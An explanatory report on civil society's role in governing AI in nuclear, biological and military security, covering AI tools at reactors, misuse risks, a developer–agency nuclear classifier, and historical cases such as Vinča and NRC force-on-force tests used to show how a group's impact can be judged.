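# What civil society groups can contribute to governing AI in nuclear, biological and military security

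## Who the groups are and why security-sensitive AI leaves room for them

A civil society group is a non-profit organisation outside government and industry, typically a think tank, university centre, watchdog or campaign. Such groups have worked for decades on nuclear, biological and military security. These are high-consequence security domains, fields in which one theft, attack or failure could cause mass harm. States and the organisations they license run these fields and keep much of the information secret.

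Artificial intelligence (AI) now affects nuclear, biological and military security. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and AI developers are the companies and laboratories that train them. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) calls frontier AI development, nuclear power, aviation and some life sciences research "security-critical" because they pose extreme risks to national security. The term "high-consequence security domain" is narrower because it excludes aviation and includes advanced AI only where it affects nuclear, biological or military security.

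The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civilian nuclear matters, distinguishes nuclear security from nuclear safety by intent. Its 2013 publication *Objective and Essential Elements of a State's Nuclear Security Regime* defines nuclear security as preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or intentional unauthorised acts against nuclear material and facilities. A broken cooling pump is a safety problem if it failed by accident and a security problem if an intruder disabled it. Biological security applies the same distinction to dangerous pathogens.

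### Borderline cases

Two Harvard researchers, Bunn and Roth (2020), wrote the main survey of outside groups in this field, *The Past and Potential Role of Civil Society in Nuclear Security*. They count academic groups and the press as civil society, and treat governments and the nuclear industry as separate categories. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) instead separates research institutions from civil society. It assigns knowledge production and independent AI evaluation to the former, and voicing values and outside supervision to the latter. A group like the Harvard team would fall into both categories, since it researches nuclear security and also criticises governments over it. A university centre therefore counts as civil society here when it chooses its own questions and publishes its own answers, though a university that runs a research reactor is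 an operator in that role.

The press counts as part of civil society here because a reporter who publishes what an agency has kept quiet does the same work as a watchdog. A strict reading of the definition would exclude most newspapers and trade outlets because they are businesses.

Some of these groups have closer ties to government than others. The US National Academies exist to advise the US government, but as an independent body. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) is a non-governmental organisation that the Austrian foreign ministry co-founded in 2010. Both can reasonably count as civil society groups. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association is a harder case, because Bunn and Roth describe it as affiliated with the Chinese Foreign Ministry. Such an association is useful in unofficial diplomacy because it can carry ideas to officials, but it cannot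 serve as an independent check on the ministry.

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit, but it falls outside the definition because it is an industry body. Its members are AI developers, who fund it through fees and fill its operating board. The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as industry-supported and says that it does not lobby. The Forum matters here because it has funded civil society work. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025), written for the VCDNP, discusses a series of workshops that the Forum funded. The VCDNP is still a civil society group, but readers weighing its findings should know about the Forum's funding.

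Other lists of civil society groups are broader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names RAND, the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and NASSCOM among its civil society reviewers. NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry, would count as industry under the definition above.

### Who governs these fields, and what each body knows

The IAEA holds that responsibility for nuclear security "rests entirely with the State", and it helps governments only when they ask. Its guidance on material under regulatory control covers only civil uses unless a state decides to extend it, so it normally does not apply to weapons stockpiles. Within a state, several bodies share the work, and each has knowledge that the others mostly lack.

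| Body | What it does | What it knows best |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Sets and enforces the rules for a facility or technology | Security plans and inspection results across many sites |
| Operator | Runs a facility and carries out the security measures | The layout, procedures, staff and maintenance history of its own site |
| Armed forces | Buy and use weapons and command systems | How those systems work and where AI sits inside them |
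| IAEA | Writes guidance and assists states on request | How practice differs between countries, as far as states disclose it |
| AI developer | Trains frontier AI models and offers them to users | What its models can do and how people use them |

The armed forces are the hardest of these for outsiders to see into. The EU AI Act excludes systems made exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and similar exclusions exist elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defence out of its count because governments often regulate military AI through unpublished instruments, and a researcher cannot tell an unpublished rule from a missing one. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts were urging the Pentagon to tell the public more about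 its renamed AI office, as it had under the old name.

### Installed AI and misused AI

AI creates two separate problems in these fields. One comes from AI that an operator or army installs in its own systems, and the other from outsiders who misuse a publicly available model against a facility. The two problems require different knowledge, and different people can fix them.

NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, is an example of installed AI. The start-up Atomic Canyon launched it for US nuclear plants in August 2026. Staff ask it questions in ordinary language, and it searches technical and regulatory documents for the answers. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), it combines models trained on public documents from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission with the industry's proprietary records, including operating histories and corrective procedures.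 Three industry organisations helped to develop it. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* reports that it was trained on more than 53 million pages and that early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors. *IEEE Spectrum*, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reported that AI tools were offered to nearly all 94 US reactors during the year and accepted at most of them.

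NIVA finds documents and does not run reactors, so the security questions are what happens if staff trust a wrong answer from it, or if someone gains access to the records it searches. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, judged that the consequences of embedding AI across nuclear work "are not well understood", and they wrote before most of this uptake.

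Armed forces also use AI, with more direct effects. The Maven Smart System, which helps US forces combine surveillance data and identify targets, has more than 100,000 users, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 feared that such targeting could move faster than people can check it, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning. The most sensitive setting is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning and order or withhold nuclear use.

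Someone who wants to sabotage a nuclear plant could misuse an ordinary commercial AI model. Much information about civilian plants is already public, in licence applications, environmental studies and court records, but few people could read it all and draw conclusions from it. The experts whom Case Lackner and Kara consulted saw the main risk in a model's ability to gather and sort this information. They expected it to help more with choosing a target and planning than with the attack itself, because the most dangerous facilities still have guards and barriers that an attacker must physically get past. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) likewise describes frontier AI as a possible accelerant of existing threats rather than a source of new ones. Some of the experts doubted how much the newest models add, since older software can also sift large amounts of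 data.

When AI is installed, one organisation chose the system, holds the contract and can switch it off, and in the civilian case a regulator oversees that organisation. No organisation has the same control over misuse. A developer can build safeguards into its model but cannot foresee every facility in the world, and users can remove the safeguards if the developer has released the model for anyone to download and modify. An operator can strengthen its site but has no control over the model. Case Lackner and Kara conclude that developers and the nuclear side must share responsibility, with the nuclear side taking the larger part.

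Their project and the Forum's update both set installed AI aside to keep the discussion manageable, which was reasonable for a first meeting in 2025. As a result, the best-documented exchange between the two communities did not cover the problem of installed AI, which then spread through most of the US reactor fleet within a year.

### The gap between the security and AI communities

Case Lackner and Kara found "little interaction" between AI developers and nuclear security experts, and few people with expertise in both fields. Neither side can do its own job well alone. A developer that wants to test whether its model is dangerous has to know which obstacles have stopped attackers, and much of that information is classified or sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum explains that without this information, the developer will struggle to design a meaningful test or decide what result should count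 as alarming. A plant's security staff know the obstacles, but they can easily overrate or underrate how much a current model weakens them, and this changes with each new model.

Exchanges with nuclear experts can correct a developer's seemingly natural focus on testing how much a model knows about nuclear weapons. Experts at the workshops said that an attacker's main difficulty is getting hold of the material, so physical and computer security at the sites that hold it may deserve more of the testing effort than the model does.

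The two publications are weaker evidence for the gap than they appear, because both grew out of the same discussions. The VCDNP also had some interest in the remedy it proposed, regular informal meetings organised by civil society groups with links to both sides. But the AI developer Anthropic met a similar gap in separate work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. The agency could not reveal classified facts, and the company could not hand over its users' conversations. NNSA staff therefore spent a year probing Anthropic's models in a secure environment, then wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level the company could receive. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts harmless nuclear conversations from worrying ones, and tested it on hundreds of invented prompts whose labels the agency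 checked. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, though in real use it flagged some innocent conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic wrote that the engineering had been less difficult than bridging the gap between the two institutions.

This case confirms that the gap exists, but it also shows that a company and an agency closed part of it without a civil society group. Where a government has the expertise and a developer is willing to cooperate, an intermediary may add little. However, the arrangement covered only one company and one country's agency, and it dealt with conversations about weapons, not the security of particular plants. A regulator in a country with no frontier developer has no obvious company to contact. The accuracy figures also come from the company that built the tool.

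### What outsiders can add

Bunn and Roth list eight roles that civil society has played in nuclear security:

- drawing attention to the danger of nuclear terrorism
- doing research and proposing next steps
- nudging governments and industry to act
- tracking progress and holding governments and operators to account
- educating the public, officials and operators
- promoting dialogue and partnerships
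- helping to put security measures into practice
- paying for first steps, in the hope that governments will follow

They treat protest separately. It can expose a real weakness, but it can also reveal details of a shipment or distract guards.

They attribute what outside groups can offer more to their freedom than to superior knowledge. Officials and plant managers are busy running programmes and dealing with events, and seldom have time for long research or strategic thinking. An outside group can take that time, and can suggest an idea without clearing it through several departments. It can also move quickly when a small sum or an early trial would help. Finally, it can bring together people who would not otherwise meet, inviting anyone willing to come, on any subject, and choosing the questions and ground rules. This last freedom bears most directly on the gap between the security and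 AI communities, since no existing body has the job of arranging meetings between a plant's security chief and a model's safety team.

The same freedom has drawbacks, which Bunn and Roth acknowledge. Outside groups do not pay for the measures they propose or live with the inconvenience. They often lack inside information that would change their minds, and sometimes misjudge which information is sensitive. Secrecy, hostility and lack of money limit them further. The paper's central qualification is therefore that civil society's role is "complementary, never a substitute." Governments and operators make the policy, write the rules and guard the material, so a group that finds a weakness still depends on them to fix it.

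Bunn and Roth had both been paid consultants to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit that features in many of their examples, and some of the other examples are their own team's work. They offer the cases as illustrations, so the list is good evidence that groups have attempted all eight roles but weaker evidence of how often the attempts worked. The nuclear experience also may not transfer to other fields. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the nuclear field has physical barriers and mature security rules that biosecurity and cybersecurity lack.

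The Stimson Center's *Catalogue of Civil Society Activities Strengthening Nuclear Security* (2023) covers a wide range of groups, listing 46 projects from 14 organisations and three individual experts. Eight of the organisations were in North America, and the typical project lasted about a year and a half. In Ghana and Cameroon, the think tank AFRICSIS planned a workshop for parliamentarians and officials from 25 states that had not joined the main treaty on protecting nuclear material. The Union of Concerned Scientists has acted as a watchdog over US nuclear power since 1969. The World Institute for Nuclear Security, in Vienna, writes best-practice guides and certifies security managers, while NTI publishes an index that rates countries' nuclear security. A project at the University of Texas works on replacing weapons-usable uranium in reactors.

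Some entries in the catalogue may not fit the definition of civil society. Seven of the 46 projects belong to The Critical Mass, a small for-profit company working with US government money, and the catalogue also includes a professional society whose members include government and industry experts. Government funding is common among the non-profits too, with the British, Swedish, Finnish and US governments all listed as sponsors. The organisations submitted the entries themselves, so the catalogue describes their work but not its results.

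Civil society groups do six kinds of work on AI in nuclear, biological and military security: they investigate, independently check models and promises, run workshops for regulators, operators and developers, hold unofficial talks between rival states, take part in official rule-making, and share lessons from past mistakes.

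## How to tell whether a group made a difference

All six kinds of work aim to make a catastrophe less likely, but they can do so only by influencing other people's decisions. Evaluators usually describe this as a chain. An activity, such as organising a workshop on AI tools used at nuclear plants, produces an output, in this case the meeting and a report on it. The output may lead to an outcome, which is a change in a rule or practice. For example, a regulator might start asking about AI tools at inspections. That change may then lower the risk that someone sabotages a plant.

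There is less evidence at each step. Anyone can check that a report exists. A new rule is often public, but the reasons for it may not be, and a new practice at a guarded site may be secret. Nobody can directly observe a fall in the risk of an event that has rarely or never happened.

People in the field stop at different points along this chain when they describe their own success. *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Onderco, 2025) draws on more than 40 interviews, mostly with people in Western nuclear groups. A South African scholar counted conference talks and publications as impact, and a Cameroonian activist counted winning his organisation a place in discussions of national security. Campaigners pointed to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which UN member states adopted in 2017 after heavy lobbying by non-governmental groups. Onderco notes that the treaty has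 produced no disarmament, though its supporters judge it by other goals. American groups, which tend to seek working agreements between nuclear powers, were more pessimistic about the same years. Onderco leans towards "not really" on whether civil society has directly reduced the risk of nuclear use, but he credits it with building networks and bringing new people into the debate. His interviewees were judging their own field, so the findings show what practitioners believe.

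The later links are especially hard to test in security work. Success means that something did not happen, and a plant that nobody attacked looks the same whether better guarding deterred an attack or nobody planned one. Officials often cannot say why they changed course. Many people push for the same change at once, as Patricia Lewis of the think tank Chatham House told Onderco: "it's never just you, right?" Most accounts come from the groups themselves, which need successes to show their funders.

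### Methods for testing a claim

Counterfactual reasoning means estimating what would have happened without the group. Usually, something would still have been done. A government, for example, might have acted anyway, but later or in a weaker form. A group that brings a good rule forward by two years deserves credit for the rule's effects during those two years, but not for all its later effects.

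Researchers who use process tracing look for evidence within a single case and ask how likely each piece would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Some evidence can disprove a claim. For example, if a regulator had finished its draft before the group's report came out, the report did not prompt the draft. Other evidence can come close to proving a claim, such as minutes in which officials abandon a plan and give the group's argument as their reason. Most evidence is less conclusive.

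Contribution analysis suits a programme with many activities. The evaluator writes down every link from the activities to the intended result, collects evidence for each, lists what else could explain the result, and revises the account where it is weak. The evaluator usually concludes that the programme plausibly contributed to the result, which is a weaker claim than saying the result would not have happened without it.

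A short formula shows how much a piece of evidence should change one's mind:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are the odds before seeing the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

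Suppose a think tank publishes a report urging a regulator to write rules for AI tools in reactor control rooms, and three months later the regulator starts writing them. The report made a difference if the regulator would not have started that year without it. Suppose also that experience with similar reports suggests a prior probability of 0.30 that it did. The regulator's work plan from just before the report did not mention any such rules. An unplanned start like this might have a probability of 0.60 if the report mattered and 0.15 if it did not, since a secret incident or a minister's request could also explain it. The evidence is therefore four times as likely if the report mattered. Multiplying the prior odds by four gives (0.30/0.70) × 4, or about 1.71, which is a probability of 1.71/2.71, or about 0.63.

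Now suppose that the think tank takes credit for the rules in its annual report. The probability that it would do this is, say, 0.95 if the claim were true and 0.80 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.2, so the probability that the claim is true rises from 0.63 to 0.67. A newspaper story that repeats the annual report doesn't raise it further, because the reporter has no separate information.

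The result also depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 0.10, the same sudden start would have given only 0.31. The inputs are all judgements, so the second decimal place means little. The formula is useful mainly because evaluators have to estimate how likely the evidence would be if the group had made no difference, an estimate that success stories usually leave out.

By the same arithmetic, years without an attack are poor evidence that a group made a difference. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a site faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack each year and a group's work halves it. The probability of 20 years without an attack is about 0.99 with the work and 0.98 without it, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.01 even though the group has halved the risk.

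### The uranium at Vinča

In August 2002 a convoy with 1,200 armed guards took about 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in nuclear weapons, from the Vinča research institute to Belgrade's airport, and a plane flew it to Russia. The US government said publicly that the uranium was enough for two and a half bombs. Bleek reconstructed the operation in *Project Vinca* (2003), largely from interviews with people involved.

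The uranium was in fresh fuel for a research reactor that had stood idle since 1984. The institute also had a badly kept store of spent fuel, which was more a safety hazard than a weapons risk. The Serbian side would give up the fresh fuel only in return for help with the spent fuel. The US programmes said they had no legal authority to spend non-proliferation money on the spent fuel. NTI, then a new organisation, agreed to pay $5 million towards dealing with it. Bunn and Roth present the payment as one of the clearest cases of civil society making a difference.

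Two facts in Bleek's account support them. First, Yugoslav officials told American visitors in 1999 that they would not deal with the fresh fuel separately. NTI did not exist until 2001, so its offer cannot have created that demand. Second, in February 2002 US negotiators offered $700,000 for the fresh fuel, under orders not to mention NTI's money, and left Belgrade after two days without an agreement. Within days, Laura Holgate, an NTI vice president, met the Serbian science minister and they reached an agreement in principle.

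The February episode does not cleanly isolate NTI's effect, even though the same minister negotiated first without NTI and then with it in almost the same week. The previous August, US diplomats had already told Yugoslavia's deputy prime minister about a package that might include NTI money. The failed talks therefore show how the Serbian side reacted when negotiators held back something it expected. It might have bargained differently if NTI had never made an offer.

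According to NTI's staff, the first question from Ted Turner, the media magnate who co-founded the organisation, was whether the US government would pay if NTI did not. Debra Cagan, the State Department official who had recruited NTI, said that the government could not pay, and the department repeated this in a public fact sheet. After the operation, other officials questioned that claim. The department had a special non-proliferation fund that it could spend even where other laws would have prevented it. One official told Bleek that the government could "absolutely" have done the work, but was unlikely to have done so in time. Others said that the fund was small, that Congress might have objected to its use for environmental clean-up, and that the department did not want to take on the spent-fuel problem.

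The legal obstacle was probably less firm than NTI was led to believe, but the reluctance behind it was real. Without NTI, the most likely outcome was a later deal, and delay was risky. Officials saw an opening after the fall of Slobodan Milošević and did not know how long it would last. Two Vinča scientists were already writing to Belgrade newspapers against the removal. Their campaign faded partly because most of the country was on holiday, and they might have found a larger audience a few months later.

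NTI was also far from the only cause. Cagan conceived the operation and overcame opposition from colleagues who did not want a private organisation involved. Russia agreed to take the fuel. In the last round of talks, US officials hinted that other aid to Yugoslavia depended on a deal and promised a donors' conference for the clean-up. The IAEA offered about $2 million. When the effort stalled after the attacks of 11 September 2001, NTI's other founder, the former senator Sam Nunn, phoned the deputy secretary of state twice. Bleek thinks such outside pressure was important, but his evidence for the calls comes from NTI, and he quotes no official on what they achieved.

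The outcome at Vinča is unusually well verified, because IAEA inspectors watched the packing and sealed the containers. It is less certain how much the risk fell. One State Department official thought people had exaggerated the danger for political purposes that he supported. A year later, the spent fuel was still there, and the IAEA had spent only about $500,000 of the money it and NTI had pledged.

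NTI also supported Bleek's research, and Energy Department officials, whom Cagan had largely shut out of the operation, declined to speak to Bleek. He thanks Bunn for comments, and Bunn and Roth cite his article for their account of the case, so the two accounts are not independent. The best evidence in the article comes from State Department officials, who had little reason to flatter NTI, since parts of their department had resisted its involvement.

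Bunn and Roth go further and say that the Vinča payment, together with years of advocacy by several groups, ultimately led the US government to launch its Global Threat Reduction Initiative, which removed weapons-usable material from many countries. This is plausible but much harder to support. The United States, Russia and the IAEA had been discussing the return of Soviet-supplied fuel since 1999. In September 2003 the US government itself paid to remove 14 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Romania, also after years of planning. Those talks might have led to a wider programme even without the Vinča payment.

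### The matching gift to the IAEA

Before September 2001 the IAEA had only a handful of people working on nuclear security. Bunn, then a paid consultant to NTI, proposed that it give the agency $1 million for this work in the hope that governments would add more. NTI's board considered the idea in the days after the attacks and made the gift conditional on governments at least matching it. The US government did so, and Bunn and Roth describe the two sums as the founding gifts of what became the agency's Nuclear Security Fund.

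A government would quite likely have paid anyway. The attacks had just made terrorism the most urgent subject in Washington, and $1 million is a small sum for a state. The matching condition does not prove otherwise, because a government that already meant to contribute could have called its contribution the match. US budget papers from before the board meeting would be a better test. If they already contained the money, the gift changed little, and if they did not, it is more likely that NTI made a difference.

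The gift may have made it easier for the IAEA to accept later private funding, which government money could not have done. The agency had previously barred private funding because it feared undue influence. Charles Curtis, then NTI's president, told Bleek that earlier NTI money for the agency's physical protection work, apparently this gift, had set a precedent that made it easier to channel the $5 million for Vinča through the IAEA. But this too is NTI's own account, and the main account of the gift comes from the man who proposed it.

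Bunn and Roth are open about such ties. Besides their consulting, they disclose that NTI has supported some of their research. Both belong to the Fissile Materials Working Group, and Bunn sits on its steering committee. They credit this coalition with ideas that governments took up at the nuclear security summits of 2010 to 2016. Bunn also directed the National Academies study that they credit with shaping US policy on surplus plutonium. Their praise should therefore persuade a reader about as much as the think tank's annual report in the invented example. Their claims may still be true, and insiders are sometimes the only people who know what happened.

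### What the MacArthur Foundation found

The MacArthur Foundation, a large US philanthropy, commissioned an evaluation of a whole programme, which made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations between October 2014 and June 2020. The programme's ultimate goal was to end the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate stockpiles of it. As interim steps, the foundation hoped for a stable system of nuclear treaties and norms by 2025 and a negotiated agreement on the material by 2030.

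In *Nuclear Challenges*, Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020) evaluated the programme for the consulting firm ORS Impact. They asked whether progress so far gave a "line of sight" to the goals, whether the foundation's theory of how its grants would work was sound, and whether opportunities remained. Their approach resembled contribution analysis. They held interviews and focus groups, surveyed grantees, studied Twitter posts and legislative actions by members of Congress, and compared the results. None of these methods compared the funded work with similar unfunded work, and the evaluators acknowledged that isolating the grants' contribution was hard.

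The choice of interviewees limits the findings further. According to the methods annex from the MacArthur Foundation (2021), 87 of the 146 interviews were with grantees and 14 with fellows from a programme that the foundation supported. Only 21 were with government officials, all American or European. Grantees had suggested most of these officials and could decline to name anyone if a call might damage a relationship. The annex acknowledges that grantees had a motive to overstate their influence, and that some held back information to protect their contacts. The findings can therefore exaggerate some successes and omit others.

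The evidence for the early links was good. Grantees had produced credible policy proposals, got them to congressional staff and officials, and kept unofficial talks going. Gienapp and colleagues also linked grantees to a few national decisions, including US funding for research on submarine fuel that cannot be used in weapons and the closure of a plutonium fuel project in South Carolina. Credit for the closure is hard to assign. Bunn and Roth also say civil society groups played a key role in it, but they add that the project became vulnerable when its costs soared. Rising costs might have ended the project without any campaign.

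The evidence did not extend to the later steps in the chain. The numbers of nuclear-armed states and weapons had not risen, but the evaluators could not connect either result to the grants. The treaty system was considerably weaker in 2020 than at the start, after the US withdrew from several agreements, and the evaluators saw no clear path to a stable system by 2025 or to the final goal. They described much of the grantees' effect as "palliative", meaning that it slowed a decline. This may well be right, but it is hard to test, because almost any decline would fit the claim that things would otherwise have been worse.

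In February 2021 the MacArthur Foundation announced that it would end its nuclear grant-making in 2023, after a final programme of about $30 million. Writing for the foundation in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater explained that it could not see how to reach the programme's goals in the time it had set. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that received $400,000 from MacArthur against a budget of $1.6 million, thanked the foundation but found the decision "puzzling". In *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, it asked why the board had not changed its goals and moved the money to nuclear work with clearer prospects. Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, objected that the exit came at a bad time, with US relations with both Russia and China frayed. An opinion piece in The Hill treated the decision as less surprising and suggested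 that the board, like several funders before it, had lost faith in gradual arms control.

The critics had a financial interest in the answer, but they are right that finding one very ambitious goal out of reach by a certain date does not show that the work was worthless. The MacArthur Foundation itself warned that applying the findings to the wider nuclear field would be "a misuse" of them. But a foundation still has to choose between nuclear work and other causes, and the evaluation did not address that choice.

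There is also a case for judging such grants over decades. Bunn and Roth recount how a Harvard team assessed the dangers of the Soviet collapse and then helped draft the law that paid for securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. If most of the value comes from rare opportunities like that, an evaluation of five unproductive years will miss it. But supporters could say the same of any unproductive period, so they need evidence that groups were ready to use the next opportunity.

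The MacArthur Foundation's later account of the evaluation is more flattering than the original. *Nuclear Challenges*, the foundation's web page on the closed programme, says the evaluators found that grantees had "a significant impact towards reducing the risk posed by nuclear weapons". The evaluators had reported progress on short-term outcomes, some of it towards smaller stocks of nuclear material. The page does repeat that there was no clear path to the programme's goals, but its summary presents progress on intermediate steps as an effect on nuclear risk itself.

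The final programme had more modest aims, such as bringing new people into the field and keeping core organisations going. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) drew on 62 interviews, 30 of them with people outside the grantee organisations, a better balance than before. It reported "good progress" on sustaining core organisations, although fewer than half of those had found any replacement funding and most were worried about the future. Goals close to a programme's activities are easier to meet and measure, but meeting them is weak evidence of an effect on nuclear risk.

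Such studies are rare, and Onderco calls comprehensive evaluations of philanthropic funding "remarkably scarce". ORS Impact also wrote the other substantial evaluation in the nuclear field, *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), which covered another foundation that was leaving the field.

### A scale of evidence

The cases above suggest a rough scale for claims that a group made a difference.

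| Level | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The group, its funder or a close associate says that the work mattered | NTI's matching gift to the IAEA |
| 2 | Documents or people outside the group confirm that decision-makers received or used the work | MacArthur grantees' proposals reaching officials |
| 3 | A researcher traces the case, tests other explanations and has testimony from people with no reason to favour the group | NTI's part in the 2002 Vinča deal |
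| 4 | Someone independent compares results with and without the work | None of the cases above |

For level 4, a group might choose 10 of 20 similar sites at random and train the guards there. An inspector who did not know which sites had the training would then test all 20. Few governments would allow this at nuclear plants, but it is more feasible where outsiders can run the test themselves.

Each level applies to a single claim, not to a whole project. The claim that NTI helped to close the Vinča deal in 2002 reaches level 3, though it is somewhat weaker because NTI supported the research. The claim that Vinča led to a worldwide removal programme remains at level 1.

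## Investigations from public records, leaked documents and test purchases

Investigators uncover facts that a government, operator or company has kept quiet or overlooked, hoping that someone with authority will act on them. They usually start with a lead, such as a worried employee or an odd line in a public document. They then collect material, check it against independent sources, decide what is too dangerous to print, and publish the rest. The organisation concerned may then respond.

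Each way of collecting evidence misses something. Outsiders can request government records under freedom-of-information laws, but agencies can black out whatever they consider sensitive, which in nuclear security may be most of a document. Procurement files show what an army bought and from whom, but seldom how it uses the purchase. A satellite image can show a new building but not the software running inside it. Insiders can fill some of these gaps, though each sees only part of an organisation and some have a grievance against it. Test purchases give unusually direct evidence, because the investigator places an order and sees what the seller does, but they work only for things that are for sale.

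An accurate investigation may not change anything, so careful work can score low on the four-level scale of evidence, which rates only the claim that a group made a difference.

### The mock attacks on nuclear plants

In the 1990s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tested the guards at nuclear power plants with force-on-force exercises, in which mock attackers tried to reach enough safety equipment to cause a meltdown. Three people ran the programme on $90,000 a year. By 1998 they had tested 57 of the 68 plants, and the attackers had won at 27 of them, or 47%, even though the owners knew the date and had added guards. Some owners complained that preparing for one exercise could cost a plant up to $800,000. The NRC's staff ended the programme in 1998.

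Bunn and Roth credit the Nuclear Control Institute (NCI), a very small Washington non-profit, with reversing this decision by revealing it to the media. The dates support their account of the media's role. On 3 November 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants* (1998) quoted both internal memos opposing the closure and an NRC official who said there were no plans to resume the mock attacks. The next day, the NRC (1998) called such reports "misleading" because other inspections continued. On 10 November, the NRC (1998) announced that its chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, had ordered the staff to reinstate the programme "effective immediately".

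Jackson might have done this without the press. In a letter the following January, the NRC (1999) explained that the commissioners had taken no part in the staff's original decision, so she may have overruled it once she heard. The agency was also already reviewing the role of such tests and might have restored some version of them later. But an NRC (2024) index of agency papers lists a formal internal dissent from August 1998, and eleven inspection officials had objected in writing by the time the story ran. About three months of internal protest had not changed the decision, and the reversal came a week after the story, so the publicity probably played a part.

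NCI's own contribution is much harder to establish. The newspaper story drew on NRC staff and quoted Dan Hirsch of the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a Los Angeles group that worked closely with NCI, but it quoted nobody from NCI. For this episode, Bunn and Roth cite a conference paper by Edwin Lyman, who worked at NCI. Lyman's later account, *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026), attributes the leak to the dissenters inside the NRC. The claim that publicity reversed the decision reaches level 2, because the agency's own statements show that it answered the press and then gave way, but the claim that NCI was responsible stays at level 1.

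The meaning of the 47% figure is disputed. In a letter to a member of Congress, Richard Meserve (2003), a later NRC chairman, wrote that people sometimes mischaracterised the results, that the exercises "were not pass-fail exams", and that a weakness did not necessarily mean a real attack would release radiation. This is a fair point, because a plant's operators might still save the reactor after attackers had destroyed the equipment. However, the figure came from David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who ran the tests for the NRC, and not from outsiders misreading a partial record. Orrik said that he had measured only security. The figure therefore shows how often guards failed to protect the equipment, which is worrying in itself, but not how often an attack would have caused a meltdown.

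Investigators in this field also have to consider whether their work helps attackers. NCI's president, Paul Leventhal, told a House subcommittee that his group and Hirsch's had long worried about this (*Statement of Paul Leventhal*, 2001). They had spent some 15 years trying to persuade the NRC quietly, with little success. In 1991 they petitioned it to plan for 20 attackers in several teams, but the NRC rejected the number as not credible. Their main success was a 1994 rule requiring barriers against truck bombs, which came only after terrorists had used a truck bomb to attack the World Trade Center. In 2001 Leventhal compromised by submitting a shortened study of reactors' vulnerability to aircraft for the public record and giving the subcommittee the full version privately.

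This division of the material seems sensible because a regulator can act on the details without the public having them, but may need public pressure before it acts. The Los Angeles Times was less careful. It named a plant whose fences inspectors had recently climbed, though the story would have worked just as well without the name.

The programme's later history shows that such a victory may not last. According to Lyman, the NRC was about to let plants run their own exercises when the attacks of September 2001 made that politically impossible. In 2005 Congress required the NRC to run exercises at each plant every three years, and the failure rate has since fallen to between 5% and 10% of plants a year. But in April 2026 the commissioners ordered that, after the current three-year cycle, each plant will conduct its own exercise while the NRC observes (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*).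 The order also cuts cybersecurity inspections from every two years to every three, although Lyman warns that AI is making cyberattacks more dangerous.

Lyman, now at the Union of Concerned Scientists, based his criticism of these changes largely on the public record, and the NRC accepts much of the factual basis. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) estimates that the new inspections cost about half as much as the old ones, and presents the change as a better focus on how plants perform. Lyman thinks the NRC is giving in to industry and the White House. He does not mention that the commissioners told staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance drops significantly, but a drop is harder to notice when the plant runs the test, which weakens that safeguard. In 1998 the security manager at the San Onofre plant in California, who had no quarrel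 with the industry, compared his own drills to a practice session and the NRC's exercises to "the big game". Lyman published his article in September 2026, five months after the order, and nothing yet suggests that it has influenced the commissioners.

### What insiders told a watchdog

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a Washington watchdog, investigated US Department of Energy sites that keep material for nuclear weapons after more than a dozen insiders brought it unclassified evidence of poor security. POGO spent eight months on the work and paid Peter Stockton, who had investigated the department for Congress and then advised an energy secretary. It also consulted security analysts, department officials and soldiers who had played the attackers in exercises. Most of them stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation.

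Before publishing, POGO had qualified reviewers from inside and outside government check the text for classified information. It described specific weaknesses only after the department had dealt with them. The report was almost finished on 11 September 2001, and POGO took it straight to the National Security Council, the Pentagon and congressional committees. It became public during those briefings.

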